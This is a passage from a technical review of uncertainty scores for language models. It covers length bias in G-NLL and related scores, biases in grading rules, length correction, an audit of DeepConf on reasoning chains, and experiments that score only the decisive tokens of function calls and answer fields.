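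Santilli and colleagues suspect that the sum ranked too high in the *LM-Polygraph* tests because it shares a length bias with the word-overlap and text-similarity measures used to grade answers. In later tests, the sum lost most of its lead over perplexity on conversational questions. This fits their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the models had also changed.

### Rereading the G-NLL results

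On short answers, G-NLL's average AUROC fell from 0.826 to 0.720 when Aichberger and colleagues judged answers with a model instead of word overlap. One would expect such a drop if a length bias shared by G-NLL and word overlap had inflated the first figure. If so, scores that depend less on length should have dropped less.

| Score | Word overlap | Model as judge | Share of the distance from 0.5 that remains |
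|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.779 | 0.691 | 68% |
| Predictive entropy, length-normalized | 0.799 | 0.705 | 68% |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.807 | 0.709 | 68% |
| Mean NLL | 0.815 | 0.713 | 68% |
| G-NLL | 0.826 | 0.720 | 67% |

Discrete semantic entropy, which uses no token probabilities, and mean NLL, which divides by length, both lost about the same share of their advantage over chance as G-NLL. A bias specific to sums can account for only a few thousandths of G-NLL's drop of 0.106. The bias is probably this small because the word-overlap results cover only short phrases, whose lengths don't vary much.

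The formula for independent errors predicts this uniform shrinkage, with $a + b - 1$ at about 0.68. The judge may have made more random mistakes than the word-overlap rule, or word overlap may have favoured every uncertainty score to a similar degree, for instance by accepting common names more readily than rare ones. These averages can't distinguish between the two explanations. The difference matters little for comparing the methods, because the order of the five scores is the same in both columns, but it makes the absolute level of 0.826 harder to trust.

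On full sentences, where length varies more, Aichberger and colleagues used only the judge, so word-overlap bias can't explain why the sum beat the mean there by 0.07. Longer sentences might actually have been wrong more often, but Santilli and colleagues found length to be the weakest predictor under similar conditions: one-sentence answers, two of the same three question sets, and a model as judge. It is therefore more plausible that near-certain words diluted the mean, although the two experiments used different models.

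### Choosing a grading rule to suit a method

A researcher who can choose the grading rule can make almost any method look good. To measure this effect, Ielanskyi and colleagues ranked 14 uncertainty scores on a series of question-answering tests and counted how often each reached the top three. They did this first by averaging over several judges, then by picking the grading rule that helped each score most.

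| Score | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favourable rule |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Maximum token NLL | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |

Three of the four researchers had proposed G-NLL, so the first row shows how easily others could inflate the results of their own method. The second row conflicts with the finding that length comes last under model judges. Here length reached the top three nearly as often as G-NLL, even with several judges. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't know the answer may write a longer and emptier one. Santilli and colleagues used a prompt that demands one brief sentence, which leaves less room for this. The usefulness of length as an uncertainty score probably depends on how freely the model may write.

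Some grading rules are also biased against short answers. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words, and BLEU counts shared sequences of up to four words. In their standard implementations, ROUGE-2 returns zero if the answer or the reference has fewer than two words, and BLEU does so if either has fewer than four. Most reference answers in these datasets have only one or two words, so BLEU gives zero even to a correct answer such as "Paris".

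Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend several changes to how researchers test uncertainty scores:

- Where a judge is unavoidable, compute the AUROC separately for several judges and prompts, and average the results. With a single judge the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04. Four judges halved it, and more than about ten added little.
- Include tasks with an exact check. They used programming problems with unit tests and writing tasks with constraints that a program can verify.
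- Test whether the score rises for questions that have no answer, and for inputs damaged on purpose, for example by shuffling the words of the passage that contains the answer.
- Combine the results with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each combination of model and dataset counts as a game between two uncertainty scores, and the one with the higher AUROC wins.

A standard deviation of 0.04 is large next to G-NLL's average lead of 0.014 over discrete semantic entropy. It casts less doubt on that lead than the two numbers suggest, because one judge's mistakes affect both scores and partly cancel, and because the lead is an average over many settings. All the judge calls in their study cost about \$40, so there is little excuse for using only one judge.

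G-NLL was among the stronger methods on the tasks with unit tests, which are graded without a judge or word count that could favour short outputs. Length normalization hurt performance in every kind of test except those with damaged inputs. In those tests, answer length itself was a very strong predictor, and nobody has yet explained why.

### Subtracting the length trend

Instead of dividing by length, one can estimate how a score usually changes with length and remove that trend. This is the method that Vashurin and colleagues call UNCERTAINTY-LINE. It has two steps when quality doesn't depend on length:

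1. Collect outputs from the model on similar inputs, record the score $u$ and the length $|y|$ of each, and fit a straight line $\hat u = \alpha |y| + \beta$. This requires no labels.
2. For a new output, use the residual $u - \hat u$ as the score. It shows how uncertain the output is compared with others of the same length.

Suppose the fitted line is $\hat u = 0.5 + 0.05\,|y|$. A 40-token translation with a sum of 3.0 is 0.5 above its expected value of 2.5. A 10-token translation with a sum of 1.6 is 0.6 above its expected value of 1.0. The raw sum ranks the longer translation as less certain, and the corrected score reverses the order.

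If quality changes with length, subtracting the whole trend would remove useful information. The method then needs some outputs with quality labels to fit a second line, $\hat q = \delta |y| + \gamma$, which predicts quality from length. The corrected score becomes $u - \hat u - \hat q$. Longer arithmetic solutions, for example, have lower expected quality, so subtracting $\hat q$ raises their uncertainty again.

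Vashurin and colleagues tested the method on news summaries, arithmetic problems and eight translation sets, and used the label-free version only for translation. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for Llama 3.1 8B, with translation quality measured by the automatic metric COMET.

| Task | Sum | Sum, corrected | Mean NLL | Mean NLL, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, average of eight sets | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
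| News summaries | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The correction helped the sum most on translation, where its length trend was spurious. On Finnish-to-English, the ratio rose from 0.19 to 0.47. The corrected sum beat the uncorrected mean on average, so much of the sum's weakness on translation comes from a trend that the correction can remove without labels. The mean also improved, because it had a length trend too, though a smaller one in the opposite direction.

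On arithmetic, the length correction barely helped the sum. With Gemma 2 9B, the sum stayed at 0.30, while the mean rose from 0.25 to 0.36. The uncorrected sum already rises with length, which is appropriate when longer solutions are more often wrong. The uncorrected mean falls with length, and the correction replaces that misleading trend with one learned from labelled answers. Part of the mean's improvement therefore comes from information about length, not from token probabilities. Vashurin and colleagues did not test length alone, which would have shown how large that part is.

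A straight line is also a rough description of the trend. On the translation sets, using a quadratic curve instead raised Llama's average from 0.46 to 0.49 for the sum but lowered it from 0.49 to 0.43 for the mean. The line is fitted to one model on one kind of task, so users would have to refit it after changing either. They would also need labels unless they already knew whether quality varies with length.

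### DeepConf and the length of reasoning chains

Length varies far more in the reasoning that models write before answering, which can run to thousands of tokens. Sampling several chains of reasoning for a math problem and taking the most common answer can improve accuracy. DeepConf uses a confidence score to discard unpromising chains before this vote or stop them early.

The score starts from the $k$ most probable candidates at each step, usually $k = 20$. If their probabilities are $p_t^{(1)} \ge \dots \ge p_t^{(k)}$, the token confidence is

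$$c_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_t^{(j)}.$$

A high $c_t$ means high confidence, unlike a high negative log-likelihood. When one candidate has nearly all the probability, the other 19 have tiny probabilities, whose negative logarithms are large and raise the average. DeepConf then averages $c_t$ over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and takes the lowest window average as the chain's score. Unlike G-NLL, this score depends on the top 20 candidates at each step rather than on the likelihood of the token the model chose, and it applies to sampled chains rather than a greedy answer.

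In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) audited the score on 8,000 chains from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with 16 chains for each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 problems from GSM8K. Mallappa compared right and wrong chains for the same problem, which controls for problem difficulty, and left out chains that hit the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer.

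Mallappa measured what the score adds beyond chain length by subtracting each problem's average from both the score and the logarithm of chain length, fitting a single line to predict the centered score from the centered log length, and computing AUROC from the residuals.

| Ranking | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf score, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

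Length alone distinguished right from wrong chains better than the confidence score did on MATH500, and equally well on GSM8K. With length removed, the confidence score was at chance level on both. The comparison can only use problems with both right and wrong chains, which left 31 on MATH500 and 96 on GSM8K. The 95% interval for the length-removed score on MATH500 runs from 0.372 to 0.607, so the confidence score could still carry a modest signal independent of length.

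The cause is partly the same as for the maximum token NLL, since a longer series tends to have a lower minimum. Averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't remove this effect, because confidence drifts slowly, over hundreds or thousands of tokens. If confidence fluctuated independently from token to token, averaging would shrink the fluctuations by a factor of about 45 and almost eliminate the effect.

Mallappa confirmed this within single chains. As the examined part grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window average on MATH500 fell by 0.74. After the tokens were shuffled, which keeps their confidence values but removes the drifts, it fell by only 0.15. In an artificial series with the same pattern of drifts but random timing, it fell by 1.10. The drifts alone can therefore produce the decline, even if the model isn't getting less sure of its reasoning.

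This mechanism matters less on GSM8K, where 75% of the answered chains were shorter than one window. For those chains, the score is the mean confidence, which also fell with length on that dataset.

Filtering by the score didn't reliably improve the vote either. On MATH500, the full vote was right on 92.0% of problems, and no filter exceeded that. On GSM8K, the full vote was right on 91.0%, while filtered votes ranged from 87.7% to 93.3% depending on the score and the share of chains kept. Sampling fewer chains saved computation at least as well as stopping doubtful ones. With half the full computation on MATH500, sampling fewer chains gave 90.0% accuracy, while the best stopping rule gave 88.4%.

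The audit shows that a confidence score can have an AUROC well above 0.5 without adding any information about correctness beyond a token count. It covers only one small model, so it doesn't show that DeepConf fails on the much larger models and harder problems where its gains were reported. Length may relate to correctness differently in those settings.

Mallappa recommends that work on selecting chains report both length as a baseline and AUROC with length removed. If a model writes more because it is unsure, removing length also removes evidence of doubt, so the second figure can understate how well the score works. That figure is still close to the right test for someone who already knows the length of every answer, because it measures what the probabilities add beyond length.

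## Controlled experiment: scoring only the decisive tokens of a function call

Answer length and flawed grading make results on free text hard to interpret. Function calls avoid part of this problem, because a program can check each call against a reference and most tokens have an obvious purpose. Ye and colleagues used function calls to test which tokens to count. They scored the same greedy calls twice, once with every token and once with only the tokens that can make a call right or wrong. Leaving out the other tokens hardly changed how G-NLL ranked the calls, but it brought the confidence values closer to the accuracy and helped a little when the system could decline to act.

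### Checking a call before it runs

A model that can call functions receives the user's request and a list of functions, each with a name, a short description and the types of its arguments. It either replies in text or writes a call. A parser turns the call into a function name and argument values, and the surrounding system runs the function. A wrong call may move money or delete a file before anyone notices the error, whereas people can still catch an error in a text reply when they read it.

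*T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an absurd wrong call by Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The request was for the area of a triangle, but the only available function computed body-mass index. The model called it anyway and passed the triangle's height as a person's height.

How confident the model should be before the system acts depends on the damage a mistake would do. *MICE for CATs* (2025) evaluates confidence scores with a utility measure that weighs the cost of a wrong call against the reward for a right one. If a right call is worth 1 and a wrong one costs $c$, running a call that is right with probability $p$ pays off on average when

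$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the system should act only when its probability of being correct is above 0.9. This rule needs an actual probability, so calibration matters as well as ranking.

### The benchmark and how it grades a call

Ye and colleagues took their requests from five task sets in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the field had no standard test before BFCL, partly because it is hard to judge whether a call is valid.

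| Task set | Functions offered | Correct response | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One | One call | 400 |
| Multiple | Several | One call | 200 |
| Parallel | One | Several calls | 200 |
| Parallel-Multiple | Several | Several calls | 200 |
| Irrelevance | None that fits | No call | 240 |

For example, a Parallel request for twenty minutes of Taylor Swift and fifteen minutes of Maroon 5 requires two calls to the same music function.

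Eight open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, with between 0.5 and 12 billion parameters, answered the requests. Each model wrote one greedy response, which the researchers graded, and ten samples at temperature 1 for the scores that need several answers.

BFCL grades a response by parsing it into an abstract syntax tree, a structured record of which functions it calls with which arguments, and comparing this with a reference. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), the comparison tolerates differences in argument order and formatting but is strict about types. For example, `area(base=10, height=5)` matches `area(height=5, base=10)`, but writing the base as the text `"10"` is an error if the function expects an integer. Unlike word overlap, this rule doesn't penalize extra words. However, *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*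 (2026) criticizes most large benchmarks of this kind for grading against a fixed reference, and BFCL shares this weakness. A call that would have helped the user counts as wrong if the reference doesn't allow for it.

Ye and colleagues excluded responses that the parser couldn't read, reasoning that such a call never runs and so can't do harm. These made up 3.4% of responses on average, but 168 of 1,000 for Gemma 3 4B. Counting them as errors instead barely changed the ranking of the uncertainty scores (rank correlation 0.94).

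The researchers also pooled the task sets. Unlike accuracy, AUROC on a mixture is not the weighted average of its values on the parts. A score can rank calls well within each task but poorly across the mixture if its typical values differ between tasks for reasons unrelated to errors. A deployed system would usually apply one threshold to every kind of request, so the pooled results are closer to real use.

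Irrelevance requests entered the pool only when the model made a call, and all those calls are wrong. The number that entered ranged from 37 of the 240 for Qwen3 4B to 215 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

### Results with every token counted

The table gives the AUROC of each score, averaged over the eight models. Semantic entropy here groups two samples only if they are identical strings.

| Requests | G-NLL | Mean NLL | Maximum token NLL | Semantic entropy | Length |
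|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Multiple | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Parallel | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Parallel-Multiple | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| All four combined | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| All four and Irrelevance | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

G-NLL came first everywhere except on Parallel, usually by a small margin. Predictive entropy and asking the model whether its own call is correct both scored 0.68 on the four tasks combined. The individual task sets contain few mistakes. On Multiple, for example, the models got about 90% of the 200 requests right, leaving around 20 wrong calls per model. A single model's AUROC has a standard error of 0.065 on Multiple, compared with 0.025 on the combined set.

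The length column helps explain the gap between the sum and the mean. Within a task, token count predicts errors poorly. It predicts them better when the tasks are combined, because requests that need several calls produce longer responses and more mistakes. Average accuracy was just under 92% on Simple and 79% on Parallel-Multiple. The sum rises with length, and its AUROC stays at 0.76 on the combined set, while the mean's AUROC drops to 0.71, below its result on any of the four tasks.

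So part of the sum's 0.05 lead over the mean on the combined tasks probably comes from counting tokens. That is legitimate as long as longer responses are wrong more often, but this relationship depends on the mixture of tasks. Adding the Irrelevance calls removes it, and the sum's lead shrinks to 0.01.

### Clustering samples by syntax tree

Semantic entropy usually uses a second language model to decide which samples have the same meaning, but this works badly on code. For Qwen2.5 7B on the combined tasks, it gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.75 when the researchers grouped only identical strings. They attribute this to the second model applying the wrong notion of equivalence, since two calls are equivalent if they pass the same values to the same functions, regardless of how a model trained on prose interprets their wording.

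Requiring identical strings is too strict, however, because a call with its arguments in a different order does the same thing. Ye and colleagues therefore grouped the samples by syntax tree, as in the grading. This raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy on all eight answerable sets, by 0.01 to 0.03, and brought it to 0.74 on the combined tasks. It did not improve the AUROC on the two sets with Irrelevance calls.

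Semantic entropy did no better than G-NLL even with this repair, because the samples rarely differed in meaning. Ten samples formed 3.4 groups on average, compared with 6.4 on questions from Natural Questions. When Qwen2.5 7B wrongly added the year 1882 to its request about a Rodin sculpture, all ten samples made the same mistake, and some differed only in their quotation marks, so the entropy was low. G-NLL still reflected the lower probabilities in the greedy call.

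Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5 improved semantic entropy by up to 0.04, and drawing 30 samples instead of ten improved it by up to 0.03. With either change, semantic entropy could match G-NLL on answerable requests or beat it by up to 0.02, but it still scored lower on the sets that include Irrelevance calls. At the default settings, the median difference across models favoured G-NLL on all ten sets but was statistically significant only on the two with Irrelevance calls. On answerable requests, the two scores are about equally good. The greedy responses from all eight models took about 40 minutes to generate, and the ten samples took three hours.

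The experiment also tests the probability of the most likely meaning, a measure that Aichberger and colleagues had derived but not tested. The share of samples in the largest group estimates this probability, and syntax trees make the grouping nearly exact. The estimate is crude with only ten samples. It had an AUROC of 0.74 on the combined tasks, slightly below G-NLL.

### Which tokens decide a call

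Ye and colleagues define semantically meaningful tokens as those at positions where the model has to choose between tokens that are likely to lead to a right or a wrong call. These are the content tokens of a function call. In their scheme, such tokens determine

- whether the model makes a call or declines,
- which function it calls,
- which arguments it includes,
- what values the arguments have, and
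- how many arguments and calls there are.

A short program finds these positions from the text alone. For example, when asked for the area of a triangle with base 10 and height 5, a Qwen or Gemma model should answer `[calculate_triangle_area(base=10, height=5)]`. The tokenizer might split this into 14 tokens.

| Tokens | Counted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `[` | Yes | Starts a call instead of a refusal |
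| `calculate` | Yes | Selects the function |
| `_tri`, `angle`, `_area` | No | Complete the function's name |
| `(base` | Yes | Selects an argument |
| `=` | No | Syntax requires it |
| `1`, `0` | Yes | Give the value |
| `,` | Yes | Commits the model to another argument |
| `height` | Yes | Selects an argument |
| `=` | No | Syntax requires it |
| `5` | Yes | Gives the value |
| `)]` | Yes | Ends the arguments and the calls |

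The program goes through the tokens from left to right and counts the first token, every comma and closing bracket, and everything between an equals sign and the next separator. For the name of a function or argument, it counts only the first token. Here it counts 9 of the 14 tokens.

Ministral writes its calls in JSON, a common format for structured data, so the same call looks like this:

`[{"name": "calculate_triangle_area", "arguments": {"base": 10, "height": 5}}]`

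A separate program skips the words `name` and `arguments` and most of the quotation marks and colons, which are now part of the template. It finds function names, argument names and values mainly by looking two tokens after a colon or after a comma between arguments, because a quotation mark or a space usually comes first. From there, it keeps everything up to the next quotation mark or separator.

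As published, the JSON version therefore keeps the whole name of a function, while the Python version keeps only the first token. The difference matters when several names start with the same token. In BFCL's example of a Multiple request, a function for triangles has the optional arguments `get_area`, `get_perimeter` and `get_angles`. If the tokenizer separates `get` from the rest, the Python version counts `get`, which all three share, and drops the token that distinguishes them, so the score does not reflect any uncertainty about which argument to include. Ye and colleagues call their rule a simple heuristic and accept that others might define the tokens differently.

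Each output format needs its own program, but writing one takes little work. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 the Python version and ten sample outputs from each of Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral, and asked it to write a version for Ministral's JSON. The generated program kept 57% of Ministral's tokens, the hand-written version kept 54%, and the two selected nearly the same ones. AUROC differed by 0.001 on average and by at most 0.004. The overlap in tokens is better evidence of success than the match in AUROC, because dropping almost half of the tokens barely changes AUROC.

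Scoring a fixed position, such as the first token, would be simpler still but would often miss the choice of function. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) notes that the first token of a response to a BFCL request is rarely the function's name.

### The ranking barely changes

Counting only the selected tokens raised G-NLL's average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.78 on the four combined tasks. Across all ten task sets and combinations, the average rose by 0 to 0.02, which looks like a small but consistent improvement.

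A comparison within each model doesn't support that reading. On the combined tasks, the median change was zero, so the average gain came from a minority of the models. The median change was positive on four of the ten sets, negative on four and zero on two. It was never larger than 0.017, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A test with only eight models can easily miss a small gain, so these results don't rule one out.

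This outcome is unsurprising because most format tokens in these calls have probabilities close to 1, so removing them from the score seldom changes which of two calls scores higher.

### Calibration improves

To measure calibration, Ye and colleagues undid the logarithm to get confidence values between 0 and 1. For G-NLL, this gives the probability of the whole call, $\exp(-\text{G-NLL})$. They compared these values with accuracy using a smoothed version of the expected calibration error, which avoids the sudden jumps that bin boundaries can cause.

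| Score, four tasks combined | Error, all tokens | Error, selected tokens | Direction with all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 0.147 | 0.091 | Underconfident |
| Maximum token NLL | 0.075 | 0.053 | Slightly underconfident |
| Mean NLL | Largest of the scores tested | Almost unchanged | Strongly overconfident |

When all tokens were counted, calls with a G-NLL confidence of 0.7 were right more than 70% of the time, so the confidence was too low. Leaving tokens out can only raise it, so counting only the decisive tokens moved it in the right direction.

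The mean hardly changed because scoring fewer tokens shrinks both its numerator and its denominator. Suppose a call has 30 tokens with a total negative log-likelihood of 0.30, and the 16 selected tokens account for 0.20 of this. Scoring only those tokens raises the confidence from the sum from 0.74 to 0.82. The confidence from the mean goes from 0.990 to 0.988, still far above the models' average accuracy of about 87%, because argument values also contain many near-certain tokens.

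G-NLL most likely remained underconfident after the restriction, although its error of 0.091 has no sign. The maximum scores only the least likely selected token, whose probability is always at least as high as the product of all the selected tokens' probabilities. If the product were overconfident by 0.09 on average, the maximum would be overconfident by at least as much, but its error is only 0.053.

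### Whether rescaling would do the same

Ye and colleagues did not try Platt scaling or similar methods, reasoning that their main question was which score to prefer and that rescaling does not change the ranking. They acknowledge that rescaling would shrink the calibration differences they report. They expect it to work well for the sum, the mean and the maximum, because accuracy rises fairly steadily with each of these confidence values.

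So rescaling could probably match the gain from selecting tokens, and might exceed it. In the 30-token example, multiplying the full sum by two thirds raises the confidence from 0.74 to 0.82, as dropping 14 tokens did. A single constant fitted to some labelled calls would correct the general underconfidence in the same way.

The maximum over all tokens has an error of 0.075, compared with 0.091 for the restricted sum, and it needs neither labels nor a program to select tokens. However, it scored lower than the full sum on ranking, at 0.72 against 0.76.

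Selecting tokens has the advantage of requiring no labelled calls. It might also hold up better than a fitted curve when the requests change, because the selection depends on the output format and not on the model's accuracy on a particular dataset. Nobody has shown this yet. A direct test would compare the restricted sum with a rescaled full sum on requests unlike those used for the fit.

This argument does not cover two cases. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a temperature before computing the token probabilities can change the order of calls with different lengths, so it does more than rescale the score. An increasing curve also cannot correct the model's stated confidence in its call, because accuracy did not rise steadily with that confidence. Calls with a stated confidence near 0.2 were right about 75% of the time, those near 0.5 only 63%, and those near 0.8 about 90%.

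### Small gains when the system can abstain

Selecting tokens improved the prediction rejection ratio on all ten sets, so it did more than rescale the confidence, which would have no effect on selective prediction. The table shows the results for the four combined tasks. The ratio covers systems that reject up to 30% or 50% of the calls. The last row is the area under the curve of error rate against coverage, rescaled so that 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 is a random one.

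| Measure | G-NLL, all tokens | G-NLL, selected tokens | Semantic entropy, syntax trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Rejection ratio, up to 30% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Rejection ratio, up to 50% | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Area under risk curve (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

The rejection ratio depends only on the most uncertain calls, while AUROC compares every right call with every wrong one. Ranking the most uncertain calls better can therefore improve the ratio noticeably while barely changing AUROC. Removing an occasional low-probability quotation mark from the sum could plausibly have this effect.

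The evidence for it is modest. The gains of 0.04 and 0.05 are about as large as the standard error for a single model. The ten sets also overlap, since six of them are combinations that contain the other four, so winning on all ten is much weaker evidence than ten independent wins would be. Ye and colleagues decided against a significance test on these counts for the same reason.

Semantic entropy beat the full G-NLL on all eight answerable sets when the system rejected up to 30% of the calls, which AUROC alone would not have shown. Its area under the risk curve is poor, probably because the entropy is always zero when all ten samples have the same meaning. Semantic entropy then can't rank the calls that look safest, and those calls carry the most weight in that measure.

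Rejecting the 30% of calls with the highest restricted G-NLL raised average accuracy from just under 92% to 96% on Simple, and from 79% to 86% on Parallel-Multiple. Out of 1,000 Simple requests, the models made a little over 80 mistakes, and about 28 of them remained among the 700 calls that the system would run. The filter stopped about two thirds of the mistakes but also held back nearly 250 correct calls.

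A much stricter filter still leaves some errors. Among the 10% of calls with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy on the combined tasks was about 97%. A bank that can tolerate only one wrong transfer in a hundred couldn't rely on this score alone with these models, however many calls it rejected.

### Calls that should never happen

G-NLL had its highest AUROC, 0.81, on the combination of Simple and Irrelevance requests. Malagnino and colleagues tested it more strictly on the same kind of mistake. They set each score's threshold to block 5% of the calls that users needed, then measured how many inappropriate calls it stopped. They used nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Some models ran in two output modes, giving 14 configurations, eight of which reason before answering.

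| Score | Inappropriate calls stopped |
|---|---|
| First-token log-probability | 20.0% |
| G-NLL | 20.6% |
| Mean entropy of the next-token distributions | 34.9% |
| Model's judgment of its own call | 37.2% |
| T-Lens | 52.2% |

G-NLL let through four out of five inappropriate calls. The first token, which Ye and colleagues treat as the decision whether to make a call, did almost as well alone as the whole sum. Semantic entropy with syntax trees was no better. With thresholds set on separate calibration data, it stopped 20.6% of the inappropriate calls and blocked 3.7% of the needed ones.

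Malagnino and colleagues explain that a model can be confident that it needs a function even when none of the available ones fits. Their method, T-Lens, checks the model's internal activations for signs that the function doesn't suit the request, and adds this to two measures of uncertainty. The comparison between G-NLL and entropy is somewhat uneven, because the entropy score included any reasoning the model produced, while G-NLL covered only the call. If a model chooses a function during its reasoning, the tokens of the call may show little uncertainty.

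The results were worse on two other benchmarks, where G-NLL stopped 8.7% and 11.2% of the inappropriate calls. Thresholds also transferred poorly. The researchers set them to block 5% of needed calls on BFCL's expert-written requests, but on requests from real users, the same thresholds blocked 15.5% of needed calls with the entropy score and 18.8% with T-Lens. Malagnino and colleagues computed G-NLL over all tokens, so it remains open whether selecting tokens would help detect inappropriate calls.

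### How far the results reach

The largest model in the token-selection experiment has 12 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues wanted to include the top models on the leaderboard, but most of their providers don't disclose token probabilities, and the open ones were too large for the available hardware. Small models are still relevant to function calling on phones and laptops. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be even harder to detect from the token probabilities.

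Every task has a single request and a single response. An agent working through a long task makes many calls, and each result affects what it does next. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues) criticizes the field's focus on single-turn questions and calls for a framework that covers interactive agents. A score summed over one call has no term for an error in an earlier call. If an agent looks up the wrong customer and then copies that customer's account number correctly, the model can be nearly certain of every token in the transfer call.

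Excluding unreadable calls is reasonable for a system that discards them. Many systems instead send the model an error message and let it try again, or use constrained decoding to force the output into the required format. Both methods would turn some of the excluded responses into calls that run, and constrained decoding also changes the recorded probabilities. The experiment's calibration figures and thresholds may not apply to such systems.

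## Controlled comparisons: scoring only the answer field or the exact answer words

In function calls, leaving out the format tokens barely changed how G-NLL ranked the answers. The choice of tokens matters much more when a response also contains free text. Alves and Vermeersch's experiment shows this most clearly because their model wrote its answer and explanation in separate fields.

### The answer field against the whole response

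Gemma 2 2B had to answer every question with a JSON object of this form:

`{"answer": "1912", "detailed_answer": "The Titanic sank in April 1912."}`

For the reading-comprehension questions, which made up more than 98% of the test, the first field had to contain the shortest stretch of the passage that answers the question, and the second held a one-sentence explanation. Only the first field counted towards the grade. The explanation and the JSON syntax together accounted for four-fifths of the tokens.

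Alves and Vermeersch averaged the token log-probabilities over the answer field and, separately, over the whole response. Both scores use the same responses, grades and probabilities, and differ only in which tokens they count. On 10,705 answers, the answer-field average had an AUROC of 0.80 and the whole-response average had 0.64. The 95% intervals are only 0.02 wide, so chance can't explain the gap.

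The table compares them with the other methods in the study. The last column is an average over six question-answering datasets not used in training.

| Score | Trained on graded answers | AUROC | AUROC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on activations | Yes | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Classifiers on text | Yes | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Mean log-probability, answer field | No | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Laya | No | 0.74 | 0.68 |
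| Model as judge | No | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Mean log-probability, whole response | No | 0.64 | Not reported |
| Confidence written with the answer | No | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The text classifiers read only the passage, question and answer, and needed about 75,000 graded answers to match a score that needs none. Laya is a small model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question instead of writing text. If the whole response had been counted, token probabilities would have ranked below every other method except the model's written confidence.

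Before rescaling, the answer-field score had an ECE of 0.11 and tied with Laya for the lowest Brier score, 0.13. Alves and Vermeersch give no calibration figures for the whole-response average, so the experiment shows that the narrower span improved ranking but not whether it improved calibration. They also tested only means, so the sum over the whole response might have done better or worse than 0.64.

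The evidence comes from one small model run at reduced numerical precision. For nearly all the questions, the model could copy the answer from a passage. The remaining 164 came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and on those the answer-field score was not clearly better than chance. On the six other datasets, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.63 for DROP, where many questions require counting or arithmetic, to 0.83 for simple questions about one fact in a sentence. With a 90% accuracy target, coverage fell from 71.8% on the original questions to 1.5% on the other datasets, partly because the model's accuracy was lower there (65%, compared with 81% on the original questions).

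### Syntax or explanation

Alves and Vermeersch didn't score the syntax and the explanation separately, so their figures don't show how much of the 0.16 loss came from each. The arithmetic suggests that the explanation caused most of it.

Every response has about the same number of syntax tokens. If these tokens are near-certain and far outnumber the answer tokens, the mean ranks the answers almost as the sum would, as with function calls of equal length. The sum did slightly better than the mean on short answers in Aichberger and colleagues' tests, so including syntax of this kind shouldn't make the score much worse.

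Explanations vary in length and wording, so counting their tokens can make a wrong answer look more certain than a right one. For example, the five tokens of a right answer might have a total negative log-likelihood of 0.25, and the five tokens of a wrong answer a total of 1.25. Adding eight syntax tokens with values near zero gives means of 0.019 and 0.096, so the right answer still looks more certain. If the right answer also comes with a freely worded twelve-token explanation totalling 3.60, and the wrong answer with a twelve-token explanation copied from the passage totalling 1.80, the means over all 25 tokens are 0.154 and 0.122, and the sums are 3.85 and 3.05. The wrong answer now looks more certain by either measure. An explanation also tends to repeat the answer, and the model can copy its own earlier words with near certainty even if they are wrong.

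Syntax could do more harm than this if its probabilities vary between questions. The quotation mark that closes the answer field, for instance, determines whether the answer is "Denver" or "Denver Broncos", so it is partly a content token. Alves and Vermeersch could have resolved this with the probabilities they already had, by computing one average over the answer and syntax and another over the answer and explanation.

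The order of the fields probably matters too. Here the model wrote the answer first. If it wrote the explanation first, the explanation could determine the answer before the answer field began, as can happen with a chain of reasoning.

### Finding the answer in free text

With a schema, a program can reliably find the answer by its position, although 1.9% of the responses in the experiment stopped before closing a text field, and the researchers had to repair them before grading.

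In free text, a program can extract the answer as a string and look for the tokens that spell it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this, then computes the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of those tokens' log-probabilities, along with the values for the first and last tokens. If the answer appears more than once, it is usually better to score the first occurrence, because later ones may be copies of it.

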